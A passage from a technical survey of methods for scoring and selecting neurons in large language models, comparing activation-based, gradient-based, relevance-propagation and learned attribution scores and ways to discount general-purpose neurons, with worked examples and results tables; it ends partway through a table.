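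The same study tried LAPE on the full activation $a_j$ instead of the gate part alone. The full activation is positive about half the time in every language, so firing rates barely differ between languages. With LAPE's original selection, an intervention hurt the target language 22.8 times as much as the others. Selecting by the full activation reduced that ratio to 4.5.

### Weight magnitude and Wanda

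Two other scores come from pruning, which shrinks a model by setting its least important weights to zero. Magnitude pruning scores each weight by its absolute size, $|W_{ik}|$, where $k$ is the input and $i$ the output. This score needs no data, but because the weights are the same for every prompt, it cannot be used to distinguish a neuron for refusal from a neuron for French.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda, which multiplies the weight by the size of its input:

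$$S_{ik} = |W_{ik}| \cdot \lVert X_k \rVert_2$$

Here $\lVert X_k \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares of input $k$ over all tokens. Suppose a unit has two weights, 0.5 and 2, with typical inputs of 100 and 1. Magnitude pruning removes the first weight, although it contributes 50 to the output and the second contributes 2. Wanda removes the second weight instead. Inputs can differ this much in practice, because some values inside large models are about 100 times larger than the rest.

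Sun and colleagues estimated the input sizes from 128 text sequences in a single forward pass. Removing half of LLaMA-7B's weights lowered average accuracy on seven tasks from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda and to 46.9% with magnitude pruning.

Because Wanda depends on the input text, researchers can use it to look for a behaviour. *ConceptPrune* (2024) applies it to an image generator to find the weights behind a single concept. In a language model, one can combine the scores of all the weights in neuron $j$'s output vector, $d_j$. Their shared input is the neuron's activation, so the root of the summed squares is

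$$\sqrt{\sum_i \big(|d_{ji}| \cdot \lVert a_j \rVert_2\big)^2} = \lVert a_j \rVert_2 \cdot \lVert d_j \rVert_2$$

This is the absolute value of the activation times the length of the output vector. *SafeNexus* uses a similar score, the absolute value of the mean activation times the length of the output vector, but taking the mean first lets positive and negative activations cancel again.

Wanda is designed to preserve the output of each matrix, but a large contribution to that output may hardly affect the model's answer. *Wanda++* (2025) reports that adding gradient information improved the score. Wanda also ignores signs, so it cannot distinguish neurons that promote a behaviour from neurons that suppress it.

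### Strong activation, weak effect

A high activation often does not mean a high impact on later layers and on the output, though activation scores assume that it does. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) states this assumption directly. A neuron with an activation of 6 and an output vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.6 to the residual stream, while a neuron with an activation of 1 and an output vector of length 2 adds a vector of length 2. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) makes this objection and, like *SafeNexus*, includes the length of the output vector in its score.

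Length is only a partial fix because direction matters too. A neuron may write a long vector that raises "is" and "are" equally, or one that later layers cancel. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranks the output coordinates of attention heads in two ways: by how well their activations distinguish types of input, and by how much the correct answer's log-probability falls without them. The rankings can differ because the first doesn't use the model's predictions.

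Researchers usually defend these scores on the grounds that they take little compute and only produce a shortlist. Switching off each of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons one at a time on 200 prompts would take about 92 million forward passes, while recording their activations takes 200. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects one-at-a-time testing for this reason. Activation scores also do not require the researcher to choose a target answer, which helps when a behaviour can take many forms. A causal test can then remove the false positives from the shortlist. For instance, *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) averages activations over each text to detect neurons, then sets the detected ones to zero.

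This defence is reasonable for false positives, but a causal test on a shortlist cannot find neurons that the score missed. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the activations of LAPE's English neurons with their averages from other languages did no measurable damage to the model's English. The same intervention on a larger set, which included neurons with negative activations, raised loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47. A researcher who tested only LAPE's neurons could have wrongly concluded that the model has no neurons specific to English.

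## Scoring neurons by their estimated effect on the output

The most direct way to measure a neuron's importance is to change its activation, run the rest of the model again and see how far the target metric moves. If $m(v)$ is the metric when neuron $j$ has activation $v$, the effect of removing the neuron is

$$\Delta_j = m(a_j) - m(0)$$

With contrast pairs, the researcher can instead replace the activation and measure $m(a_j) - m(a_j')$, where $a_j'$ is the neuron's activation on the other prompt. Either way, every neuron needs its own forward pass, which is impractical for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Gradients give an estimate of every neuron's effect at once.

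### Activation times gradient

The gradient $\partial m / \partial a_j$ is the rate at which the metric changes when the activation changes slightly. Suppose the metric kept changing at that rate all the way down to an activation of zero. Then

$$m(0) \approx m(a_j) + (0 - a_j)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}$$

and rearranging gives

$$m(a_j) - m(0) \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}$$

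This is a first-order Taylor estimate, and its right-hand side is an attribution score called activation times gradient. If the activation is 5.7 and the gradient is 0.1, removing the neuron should lower the metric by about 0.57. One backward pass, which takes roughly twice the compute of a forward pass, gives the gradient for every neuron at every token. Scoring every neuron on 200 prompts therefore takes 200 forward and 200 backward passes. Because first-order effects are additive, summing a neuron's scores over all tokens estimates the effect of removing it at every token at once.

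Attribution patching applies the same estimate to replacement:

$$\big(a_j - a_j'\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}$$

In the earlier agreement example, one neuron had an activation of 4.0 on both "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", and the other had 3.0 and 0.2. If both have a gradient of 0.5, activation times gradient gives them 2.0 and 1.5, while attribution patching gives them 0 and 1.4. A third neuron might distinguish "keys" from "key" without affecting the verb, in which case its gradient and score would both be zero. As Han and colleagues explain, a neuron scores high only if it responds to the contrast and the model's prediction depends on that response.

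According to *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), researchers introduced the idea in 2017 as "input times gradient", and interpretability researchers later rediscovered and renamed it.

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) applied the same idea to weights in *SNIP*, a method for pruning a network before training. It scores each weight by $|w \cdot \partial L / \partial w|$, where $L$ is the training loss, and then divides by the total over all weights. With the target metric in place of the loss, this connects directly to the neuron score. At a single token, the gradient for entry $i$ of neuron $j$'s output vector is $a_j\,\partial m/\partial r_i$, where $r$ is the residual stream after the MLP block. Adding up weight times gradient over the whole output vector gives

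$$\sum_i d_{ji}\,a_j\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial r_i} = a_j\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}$$

which is activation times gradient again. SNIP takes the absolute value of each weight's score first, so weights that push the metric in opposite directions no longer cancel.

### Two neurons that do the same job

A linear estimate can be inaccurate. For example, if a model has two neurons with activations $h_1 = h_2 = 1$ and the metric is $\min(h_1 + h_2, 1)$, the metric equals 1. Removing either neuron leaves a sum of 1, so the metric doesn't change, but removing both lowers the metric to 0.

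Activation times gradient and SNIP give both neurons a score of 0, because the metric is flat around a sum of 2. Attribution patching also gives 0 if the gradient comes from the original prompt.

Attribution patching can also take the gradient from the other prompt of the pair. Suppose both neurons are inactive there. The metric then rises one for one with each activation, so each neuron scores 1. These scores correctly match the effect of switching on either neuron alone, which would restore the metric, but they add up to twice the joint effect. This choice of gradient has the opposite weakness when both neurons must be active to raise the metric. If the metric were the larger of $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ and 0, the gradient on the other prompt would be 0 and both neurons would score 0, even though switching off either one on the original prompt would lower the metric by 1.

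### Integrated gradients and knowledge neurons

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the real activations, so it also picks up the part of the path where the metric still responds:

$$\text{IG}_j = \big(a_j - a_j'\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}\bigg|_{a' + \alpha(a - a')} d\alpha$$

The baseline $a'$ can be zero or the activations on the other prompt. In the two-neuron example with a baseline of zero, both activations equal $\alpha$ along the path and the metric is the smaller of $2\alpha$ and 1. The gradient with respect to each activation is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so each neuron scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1, which is the effect of removing both neurons. In general, the method's scores add up to the total change in the metric when all the neurons move together.

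In practice, researchers average over a few points on the path, each of which needs its own backward pass. Arora and colleagues used ten points in their work on verb agreement. Their formula moves one neuron at a time and holds the others fixed. Applying it literally would take a separate path for every neuron, and each neuron's score would be the exact effect of removing it, which is 0 in the two-neuron example. Ten backward passes can cover all the neurons only if many of them move together. If software moves one layer at a time, two redundant neurons in the same layer share the credit, but two in different layers both score 0.

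One alternative changes the input embeddings in steps and recomputes every later activation. The correct version of the score, called conductance, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation over that step. Many researchers instead multiply the average gradient by the total change in activation. The Matryoshka study found that the two versions agree closely on a standard benchmark.

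The best-known early use of integrated gradients on single neurons is *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* by Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022). They gave BERT, an early language model from Google, sentences with a missing fact and used this method to score each MLP neuron, raising its activation from zero to its actual value. To discard neurons that responded only to the wording, they kept those that scored high across several phrasings of the same fact. According to *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, a few neurons in deep layers were enough to support recall of a fact.

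In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) objected to the word "knowledge". They found that the same editing methods could also change grammatical choices, and argued that MLP weights store patterns that do not amount to knowledge. Their objection is mainly to how researchers interpret the neurons, and it applies to every score in this family. A high score means that a neuron raises the probability of "Paris" on the tested prompts, but the neuron could do this either by helping to recall the capital of France or by promoting "Paris" in any sentence about a city.

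### Relevance propagation and relevance patching

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, treats the output value as an amount of credit. It passes the credit back one layer at a time, dividing it among each layer's inputs according to their contributions, so the total stays the same.

Relevance patching does this with a modified backward pass. The model runs forward as usual, but the gradient calculation treats some quantities as constants:

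- In the rescaling step before each block, the number that the vector is divided by is a constant.
- Swish multiplies $z$ by its sigmoid, and the sigmoid is a constant.
- Attention heads take weighted averages over tokens, and the weights are constants.

Swish shows why this can help. At its minimum, near $z = -1.28$, its value is about −0.28 but its gradient is zero, so an ordinary backward pass gives no credit to anything that contributed to $z$. Holding the sigmoid constant at about 0.22 makes the slope 0.22 and the credit $-1.28 \times 0.22$, or about −0.28, which matches the value.

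Multiplication needs another rule because value times gradient counts the credit twice. In the earlier example of a gated neuron, the gate part was 2.86 and the up part was 2, which gave an activation of about 5.7. Value times gradient gives each part the full 5.7. The "half rule" divides both gradients by two, so each part gets 2.86.

Relevance patching has no rule for the invented metric in the two-neuron example, but one can treat it like Swish. The metric is 1 when the sum is 2, so it equals the sum times one half. Holding the factor of one half constant gives each neuron a score of 0.5.

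Arora and colleagues compared relevance patching with integrated gradients on verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked neurons on 300 contrast pairs, then tested the top ones on 40 new pairs by replacing the other activations with their averages. Relevance patching did better in almost all settings and used one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten. Keeping about 200 neurons almost fully reproduced the model's logit difference, and removing them almost eliminated it.

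A neuron at "keys" might work by changing which token a later attention head reads from. Relevance patching gives it no credit for this because it treats the attention weights as constants, though some variants also pass credit through those weights. Scores can also add up to the total effect and still give individual neurons the wrong share. The Matryoshka study cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) that scores which add up to the total effect and score each function in a sum separately can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to small changes in an input.

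### What redundancy does to the scores

These are the results for the two-neuron example:

| Method | Score of $h_1$ | Score of $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one neuron | 0 | 0 |
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 0 |
| SNIP | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution patching, gradient from the original prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution patching, gradient from the other prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero, neurons moved together | 0.5 | 0.5 |
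| Relevance patching | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Removing both neurons | 1 jointly | |

A score of zero can mean that a neuron is irrelevant or that another neuron would compensate for its removal. A better estimate of the effect of removing one neuron would not distinguish these cases, since the exact effect is zero in both. Testing every pair of neurons would reveal this redundancy, but in Llama-3.1-8B that would take about 105 billion forward passes per prompt.

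Integrated gradients and relevance patching detect the two neurons, but their scores do not show that the neurons are redundant. If the metric were the average of $h_1$ and $h_2$, both methods would again give 0.5 each, but removing one neuron would lower the metric by 0.5 instead of leaving it unchanged. Researchers have to intervene on groups of neurons to tell these cases apart.

The six neurons that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an" are a real example. Shilov and colleagues tested every combination of them on 100 prompts, with nearly all other MLP neurons in the same layers switched off. The mean KL divergence from the model's normal predictions was 4.56 without any of the six and 0.06 with all of them. With only the strongest neuron, in layer 14, it was 0.68. But removing that neuron from the full group left the divergence at no more than 0.07. It rose to 0.65 when they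 also removed a neuron in layer 5, and to 2.20 when they removed a third neuron, in layer 12.

Shilov and colleagues first found this group with activation times gradient, so redundancy did not hide it completely. In real models, the output probably flattens out gradually, which would give redundant neurons small scores instead of exact zeros. A small score can still be among the top five in its layer, which was all their search required.

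Some groups have no redundant neurons. One such group copies names from earlier in the text, and removing a single neuron from it raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Positive and negative scores

A positive score means the neuron's activation raises the metric compared with the baseline, so removing or replacing it should lower the metric. A negative score means the opposite. If the metric is the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure", neurons with positive scores support refusal and neurons with negative scores support compliance.

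The sign of the score is meaningful, even though the sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary. Flipping the signs of $u_j$ and $d_j$ together reverses the signs of both the activation and its gradient, so their product stays the same.

Ranking neurons by absolute score mixes those that support the correct answer with those that suppress it. Suppose three neurons score +0.9, −0.8 and +0.5. The first two have the largest absolute scores, but removing both should lower the metric by only 0.1 because their effects nearly cancel. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the top neurons barely matter. Removing the two neurons with positive scores should lower the metric by 1.4. Han and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping only positive scores, but their candidate sets then leave out neurons that suppress the correct answer.

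Averaging absolute scores makes sense when a neuron's effect changes direction between prompts. A neuron that scores +0.3 on half the prompts and −0.3 on the other half has an average score of zero but an average absolute score of 0.3. Shilov and colleagues use absolute values because they want to find any neuron that influences the prediction, in either direction. However, absolute values don't distinguish a neuron that supports the behaviour on every prompt from one whose scores are noise of about the same size. For a known behaviour, it seems better to keep the signs and list supporting and opposing neurons separately.

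### Do these scores find better neurons?

In older work, Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, estimated effects without gradients. They add a neuron's output to the residual stream at its own layer, convert the result straight into token probabilities, and measure the increase in the log-probability of the correct word $w$:

$$\log p(w \mid r + a_j d_j) - \log p(w \mid r)$$

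Here $r$ is the residual stream just before the MLP block adds its output. The score also depends on the logits of all the other words. A neuron that adds 3 to the right word's logit and 1 to each of the others has the same effect on the probabilities as one that adds 6 and 4.

Yu and Ananiadou compared this score with seven others that also need only a forward pass. For each of 3,141 factual prompts, they set the ten top-scoring MLP neurons in Llama-7B to zero. The average probability of the correct word was 21.5% before any intervention.

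| Score used to choose the ten neurons | Probability after removal |
|---|---|
| Increase in log-probability | 9.2% |
| Increase in probability | 10.0% |
| Log-probability from the neuron's output alone | 10.8% |
| Activation size × 1/rank of the correct word | 13.0% |
| 1/rank of the correct word | 18.1% |
| Length of the output vector | 21.3% |
| Activation size × length of the output vector | 22.6% |
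| Activation size | 22.9% |

The "rank" is the correct word's position among all the words that the neuron's output vector promotes. Removing the most active neurons, or those that write the longest vectors, slightly raised the probability of the correct answer. The size of a neuron's contribution to the residual stream therefore poorly predicts its effect on a particular answer.

The comparison included no gradient method, so it can't show whether this score is better than activation times gradient. The score also measures only a neuron's direct effect on the output. A neuron in layer 5 that works by activating one in layer 25 gets a low score, which probably helps explain why the top neurons in Llama-7B were all in layer 17 or later. Yu and Ananiadou search for such "query neurons" separately, by checking how well their output vectors match the input weights of the later neurons. The score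 can also miss a redundant neuron. In the two-neuron example, if $h_1$ came from an earlier layer than $h_2$, $h_1$ would get all the credit, because the metric would already be at its maximum when $h_2$ was added.

Shilov and colleagues compared scores computed with and without gradients. They used each score to choose the top five neurons per layer on a million prompts, and grouped neurons that often appeared together. They then counted how many of 852,263 prompts had a group that passed their tests of necessity and sufficiency.

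| Score | Prompts with a passing group |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient, for the model's top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient, for the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient, for the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
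| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

Scores without gradients did slightly worse than shuffled groups. Shilov and colleagues made these groups by swapping neurons between successful groups from the winning method, so the gradient score had chosen every neuron in them. This makes them a stronger baseline than their name suggests. The tests measure changes in the model's own predictions, which may account for part of the winning method's lead over the score based on the actual next token. Neither the baseline nor the measure explains the large gap between scores with and without gradients.

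### Learning the scores by training

Matryoshka attribution trains the scores directly. It starts by giving every neuron a score of zero and then repeats three steps:

1. Choose a random number $k$, and convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$.
2. Run the model on the original prompt, mixing each neuron's own activation with its activation from the other prompt. A weight of 1 keeps the neuron's own activation, and a weight of 0 replaces it completely.
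3. Adjust the scores to increase the target metric.

Because $k$ changes at every step, the method learns one ranking that should work for sets of any size. The smaller sets fit inside the larger ones like Russian dolls, hence the name. With plain gradient descent, the first training step gives, on average, a form of integrated gradients that puts more weight on the middle of the path. Later steps can account for how neurons work together.

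Other methods also learn which components to keep, but typically add a penalty for keeping too many. Arora and colleagues compared Matryoshka attribution with two of these and with several gradient methods on Llama 3.1 8B, giving each method about 5,000 backward passes per task. They kept the top-ranked neurons at each token and replaced the activations of the rest with those from the other prompt.

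The table shows two of their measures. "Strength" is the logit difference averaged over set sizes, scaled so that 0 is the model with every neuron replaced and 1 is the intact model. "Accuracy" is how often the model still scores the right answer above the wrong one, averaged with much more weight on small sets than strength gives them.

| Method | Agreement, strength | Agreement, accuracy | Addition, strength | Addition, accuracy |
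|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | 1.51 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.60 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| AttnLRP (relevance propagation) | 1.74 | 0.63 | 1.19 | 0.42 |
| Differentiable binary masking (learned) | 4.38 | 0.24 | 3.55 | 0.25 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 5.10 | 0.60 | 5.52 | 0.46 |
| Matryoshka attribution, trained more on small sets | 3.86 | 0.68 | 3.71 | 0.49 |

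Matryoshka attribution has by far the highest strength, at 5.52. It also leads the benchmark's official ranking, which uses this measure for connections between larger components, with 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. But its high strength means that the kept neurons push the output towards the right answer far more than the intact model does, probably because the method leaves out neurons that push against that answer. This is useful for strengthening a behaviour, but the ideal value for explaining how the model normally behaves is 1.

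Accuracy matters more to someone looking for a few neurons, but the advantage in accuracy is small. The version trained more on small sets beats integrated gradients by 0.02 on agreement and trails it by 0.02 on addition. Attribution patching is clearly worse on addition, at 0.27. When the components are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, it scores 0.02, no better than a random order, while integrated gradients scores 0.52. The straight-line estimate seems to become less reliable as the replaced component gets larger.

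AttnLRP has lower accuracy than integrated gradients on both tasks, whereas relevance patching beat integrated gradients in the earlier agreement study. The two relevance methods treat attention differently, and the studies also replaced discarded neurons with different values. When Arora and colleagues set discarded neurons to zero, AttnLRP did much better than a method closely related to integrated gradients. It therefore makes sense to consider the later intervention when choosing a score.

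### Recovering known neurons

Another test is whether a score finds neurons already identified by other means. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that take part in addition. They first learned which directions in the model's activations matter for the answer, then selected the neurons that write along those directions. Shilov and colleagues ranked the layer's 14,336 neurons by the absolute value of activation times gradient, using 256 prompts for each kind of question, and checked the top 40 for those 28.

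| Questions about | Known neurons in the top 40 | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 17 of 28 | 61% |
| Hours | 20 of 26 | 77% |
| Months | 13 of 16 | 81% |
| Weekdays | 14 of 15 | 93% |

A random choice of 40 neurons would usually contain none of them, so the agreement between two very different methods is strong evidence that both detect something real. The disagreements are harder to interpret. The score may have missed the other 11 addition neurons because they are redundant, or some of them may write along the right directions without much effect on the answer. The 23 neurons in the top 40 for addition that are not on the list could be false positives, or they could help in ways the original search could not detect. The test also covers only one layer, which the researchers already knew to be the right one.

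Arora and colleagues used the same known neurons to test Matryoshka attribution. With suitable training settings, it matched or beat integrated gradients, but it did no better than chance when the optimiser relied mostly on the sign of each gradient rather than its size. The other learned methods also did no better than chance at finding these neurons, although their strength scores on addition were more than three times as high as those of integrated gradients.

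## Discounting neurons that other tasks need and selecting candidates in each layer

A neuron can score high for refusal simply because the model needs it for every task. Contrast pairs filter out only some of these general-purpose neurons. Suppose one has an activation of 196 on harmless requests and 200 on harmful ones, while a neuron that responds only to danger goes from 0.2 to 3.0. The differences are 4 and 2.8, so the general-purpose neuron ranks higher. Attribution scores have a similar weakness, because a removal that ruins the model's output will usually also shrink the gap between the logits of "Sorry" and "Sure".

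### Neurons that every task needs

Removing a few neurons can disable a large model. Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for such neurons in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to the embeddings of a 30-token text, repeated this 100 times, and ranked neurons by the average change in their activations. They then set neurons to zero one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, until the text's perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

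This took between 3 and 45 neurons, depending on the model. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Neurons removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5 | 10.9 | 1.5 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |

The damaged Llama model does worse than random guessing, since a model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Qin and colleagues also tested three models of 70 to 72 billion parameters on seven benchmarks, and all three scored zero on every one. Two of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns some marks, so the models had evidently stopped producing usable answers.

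The collapse was sudden, and removing one critical neuron alone had little effect. Ranking neurons by the size of their activation or gradient did not find the critical ones, since removing 1,000 neurons chosen either way did far less damage.

Most of the critical neurons are in the down matrices, so they are probably coordinates of an MLP block's output rather than hidden units. The study's percentages are hard to interpret because they imply about 226 million neurons in Llama-3-8B, nearly 500 times the number of hidden units.

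Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for "keystone neurons" using only four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, code and a multilingual task. They count rows and columns of both MLP and attention matrices as neurons. In each matrix, they selected the units with the highest average absolute activation while the model answered a prompt, and kept only those selected on all four prompts. They then removed larger and larger groups of these neurons from the model, starting at the top of the list, to see when it failed.

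The keystone set had 30 members in Llama-3.1-8B and 90 in its instruction-tuned version, out of about 1.2 million units. In all 19 models tested, removing the set reduced accuracy to zero on four benchmarks. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, removing the same number of random units lowered general-knowledge accuracy only from 71.3% to 70.6%. Reducing all four scores to zero required removing about 144,000 random units. Ji and colleagues repeated the search with five separate groups of prompts, and the resulting sets had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.74 to 0.97, depending on the model.

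Holding the keystone neurons at their average activation did as much damage as setting them to zero, so replacing activations with averages does not prevent this kind of collapse. In Qwen3-8B, perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5 while all four accuracies fell to zero, so a researcher who checked for general damage with perplexity alone could easily have missed the collapse.

A candidate set for refusal that included a few general-purpose neurons would pass a test of necessity without being specific to refusal. Researchers discount such neurons in four main ways.

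### Set difference

The simplest way is to make two lists and subtract one from the other. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, score a model once on data that shows the behaviour and once on general instructions and answers. If $T_B(q)$ is the top $q$% for the behaviour and $T_G(p)$ the top $p$% for general use, the candidate set is

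$$T_B(q) \setminus T_G(p)$$

which means everything in the behaviour list that is not in the general list. Wei and colleagues use "neuron" for a single weight, which they score with SNIP or Wanda, and they take the top shares separately within each row of each matrix. The same subtraction works for whole neurons and for any importance score.

Here are three invented neurons. Each number is a percentile, so 0.99 means that the neuron scores higher than 99% of the others.

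| Neuron | Behaviour | General use | In the top 5% for behaviour? | In the top 5% for general use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.98 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.95 | 0.20 | Yes | No |
| C | 0.70 | 0.05 | No | No |

With both cut-offs at 5%, the set difference keeps only B. A is excluded because, although it ranks highest for the behaviour, it is almost as important for other tasks. C is excluded because it doesn't meet the cut-off for the behaviour.

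The sharp cut-offs are the method's main weakness. A neuron at 0.96 for the behaviour and 0.94 for general use would stay in the set and be treated the same as B, although it is nearly as general as A. Lowering the general cut-off to the top 10% would remove it, but also every other neuron between 0.90 and 0.95 for general use, however strongly those neurons contributed to the behaviour.

### A penalised difference

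A gradual alternative subtracts a multiple of the general score from the behaviour score:

$$S_j = B_j - \lambda G_j$$

$B_j$ is neuron $j$'s behaviour score, $G_j$ is its general score, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Eswar and colleagues use a similar score in their refusal audit, where they penalise neurons that are important for predicting ordinary text. The two scores often have different units, such as a change in logits and a change in loss, so it helps to convert both to percentiles before combining them.

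With $\lambda = 0.5$, neuron A scores $0.99 - 0.49 = 0.50$, B scores $0.95 - 0.10 = 0.85$, and C scores $0.70 - 0.025 = 0.675$. The order depends on $\lambda$:

| Neuron | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.50 | −0.97 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.675 | 0.60 |

B ranks first for any $\lambda$ between about 0.05 and 1.67, so the exact value hardly matters in this example. Above that range C ranks first, mainly because it does little in general. A very large $\lambda$ therefore fills the candidate set with neurons that are unimportant for everything, including the behaviour.

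Percentiles also discard the size of the differences between scores. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, the top 1% (143 neurons) all have percentiles between 0.99 and 1, even if the highest raw score among them is 100 times the lowest. The behaviour score should keep its sign, but the general score should usually be an absolute value, because a neuron that strongly suppresses words in ordinary text matters as much there as one that promotes them.

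Both subtraction methods drop neuron A from the candidates, though it may well be essential to the behaviour. That suits someone who wants to edit the behaviour without damaging the rest of the model. But the remaining candidates may be unable to produce the behaviour without A, so an experiment that ablates all the non-candidates should spare the general-purpose neurons. Shilov and colleagues similarly kept four widely influential neurons alongside the six that favour words beginning with a vowel.

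### Removing neurons that all tasks share

A researcher can also define "general" by comparing several specific tasks. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared seven: three tests of legal reasoning, based on Chinese, US and Swiss law, plus school mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. They scored each weight row, including those in attention, by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability. For each task they took the top 0.5% of rows across the whole model, then removed the rows that appeared on all seven lists.

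| Model | Rows on each list | Rows on all seven lists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,570 | 2,055 | 37% |
| Olmo-3-1025-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 | 20% |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | 9,338 | 1,310 | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 4,945 | 359 | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | 0% |

Seven random lists would almost certainly have no row in common. Setting all the rows on a task's list to zero nearly always brought accuracy on that task close to zero. In the two Qwen models it also lowered accuracy on nearly all the other tasks, and most lists did the same in Llama and Olmo. After Onami and colleagues took the shared rows off the lists, setting a list's remaining rows to zero lowered accuracy only on that list's task.

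In Qwen3-8B, the shared rows made up only 6% of each list, yet leaving them intact was enough to protect the other tasks. In Gemma-3-12B they made up 14%, but removing a task's full list, including the shared rows, did little harm to other tasks. A high score on all seven tasks therefore doesn't prove that the model needs a neuron for all seven. Discounting by score alone may exclude some neurons whose removal wouldn't harm other tasks, so it is worth testing the effect of removing only the shared neurons.

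The remaining lists are also smaller, and removing fewer rows from the model should do less damage anyway. In Llama, taking 2,055 rows off the list leaves 3,515. A useful control would take 2,055 random rows off the original list instead.

The accuracy figures also call for caution. Llama's score on the common-sense test fell from 83% to zero, although guessing between the two options would give 50%. The model must have stopped giving answers in the required form, so the rows may have more to do with answering this kind of question than with physical common sense. Some intact models also scored far below chance. Gemma-4-E4B, for example, got 0.8% on the same test. Removing random rows from Llama raised its score on Chinese law from 25% to 46% and lowered its score on Swiss law from 35% to 10%. A collapse to zero still differs clearly from the random control for most models, but smaller differences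 mean little.

Because the rule removes only rows that appear on all seven lists, a row that appears on six stays in, and a single unusual task can empty the shared set. This probably happened in GPT-OSS-20B, where the common-sense list barely overlapped with the others. Researchers could instead remove rows that appear on, say, five or more lists.

The choice of which tasks to subtract also determines what the remaining neurons represent. The neuron lists for the three legal tests overlapped more than most, and in three models, removing the neurons on one legal list tended to lower scores on the other two tests. Someone looking for neurons that serve law in general should therefore subtract only the non-legal tasks, because subtracting the other legal tests as well would leave neurons specific to one exam.

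### Comparing relevance across alternatives

When a behaviour has several variants, such as different languages, each can serve as the comparison for the others. LAPE compares firing rates, while *CRANE* uses relevance propagation, so a neuron must contribute to the model's prediction and not just be active.

The method first computes every neuron's relevance on many texts in each language. It then measures how unevenly the relevance is spread over the texts, using kurtosis:

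$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(R - \mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4}$$

$R$ is the neuron's relevance on a text, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation over all texts in that language. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the rest. The scores are then normalised within each layer. A good candidate for a Vietnamese neuron has a normalised kurtosis above 1 on Vietnamese texts and below 1 on texts in the other languages.

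Kurtosis is an odd choice for this purpose because it picks out neurons that matter occasionally and can miss those that Vietnamese depends on all the time. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on 10% of Vietnamese texts and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 8.1. If its relevance were 1 on half the texts, it would contribute to Vietnamese five times as often, but its kurtosis would be only 1.0, the lowest possible value. Multiplying all the relevance values by 100 would not change the kurtosis.

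*CRANE* describes ranking neurons by how concentrated their relevance is in the target language compared with other languages, but its published algorithm leaves out this comparison and selects neurons by their kurtosis in the target language alone. If the experiments followed the algorithm as written, the selected set could have included some general-purpose neurons.

The table shows the accuracy of LLaMA2-7B after zeroing the neurons in each candidate set. The random sets have the same number of neurons from the same kinds of matrices.

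| Neurons removed | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
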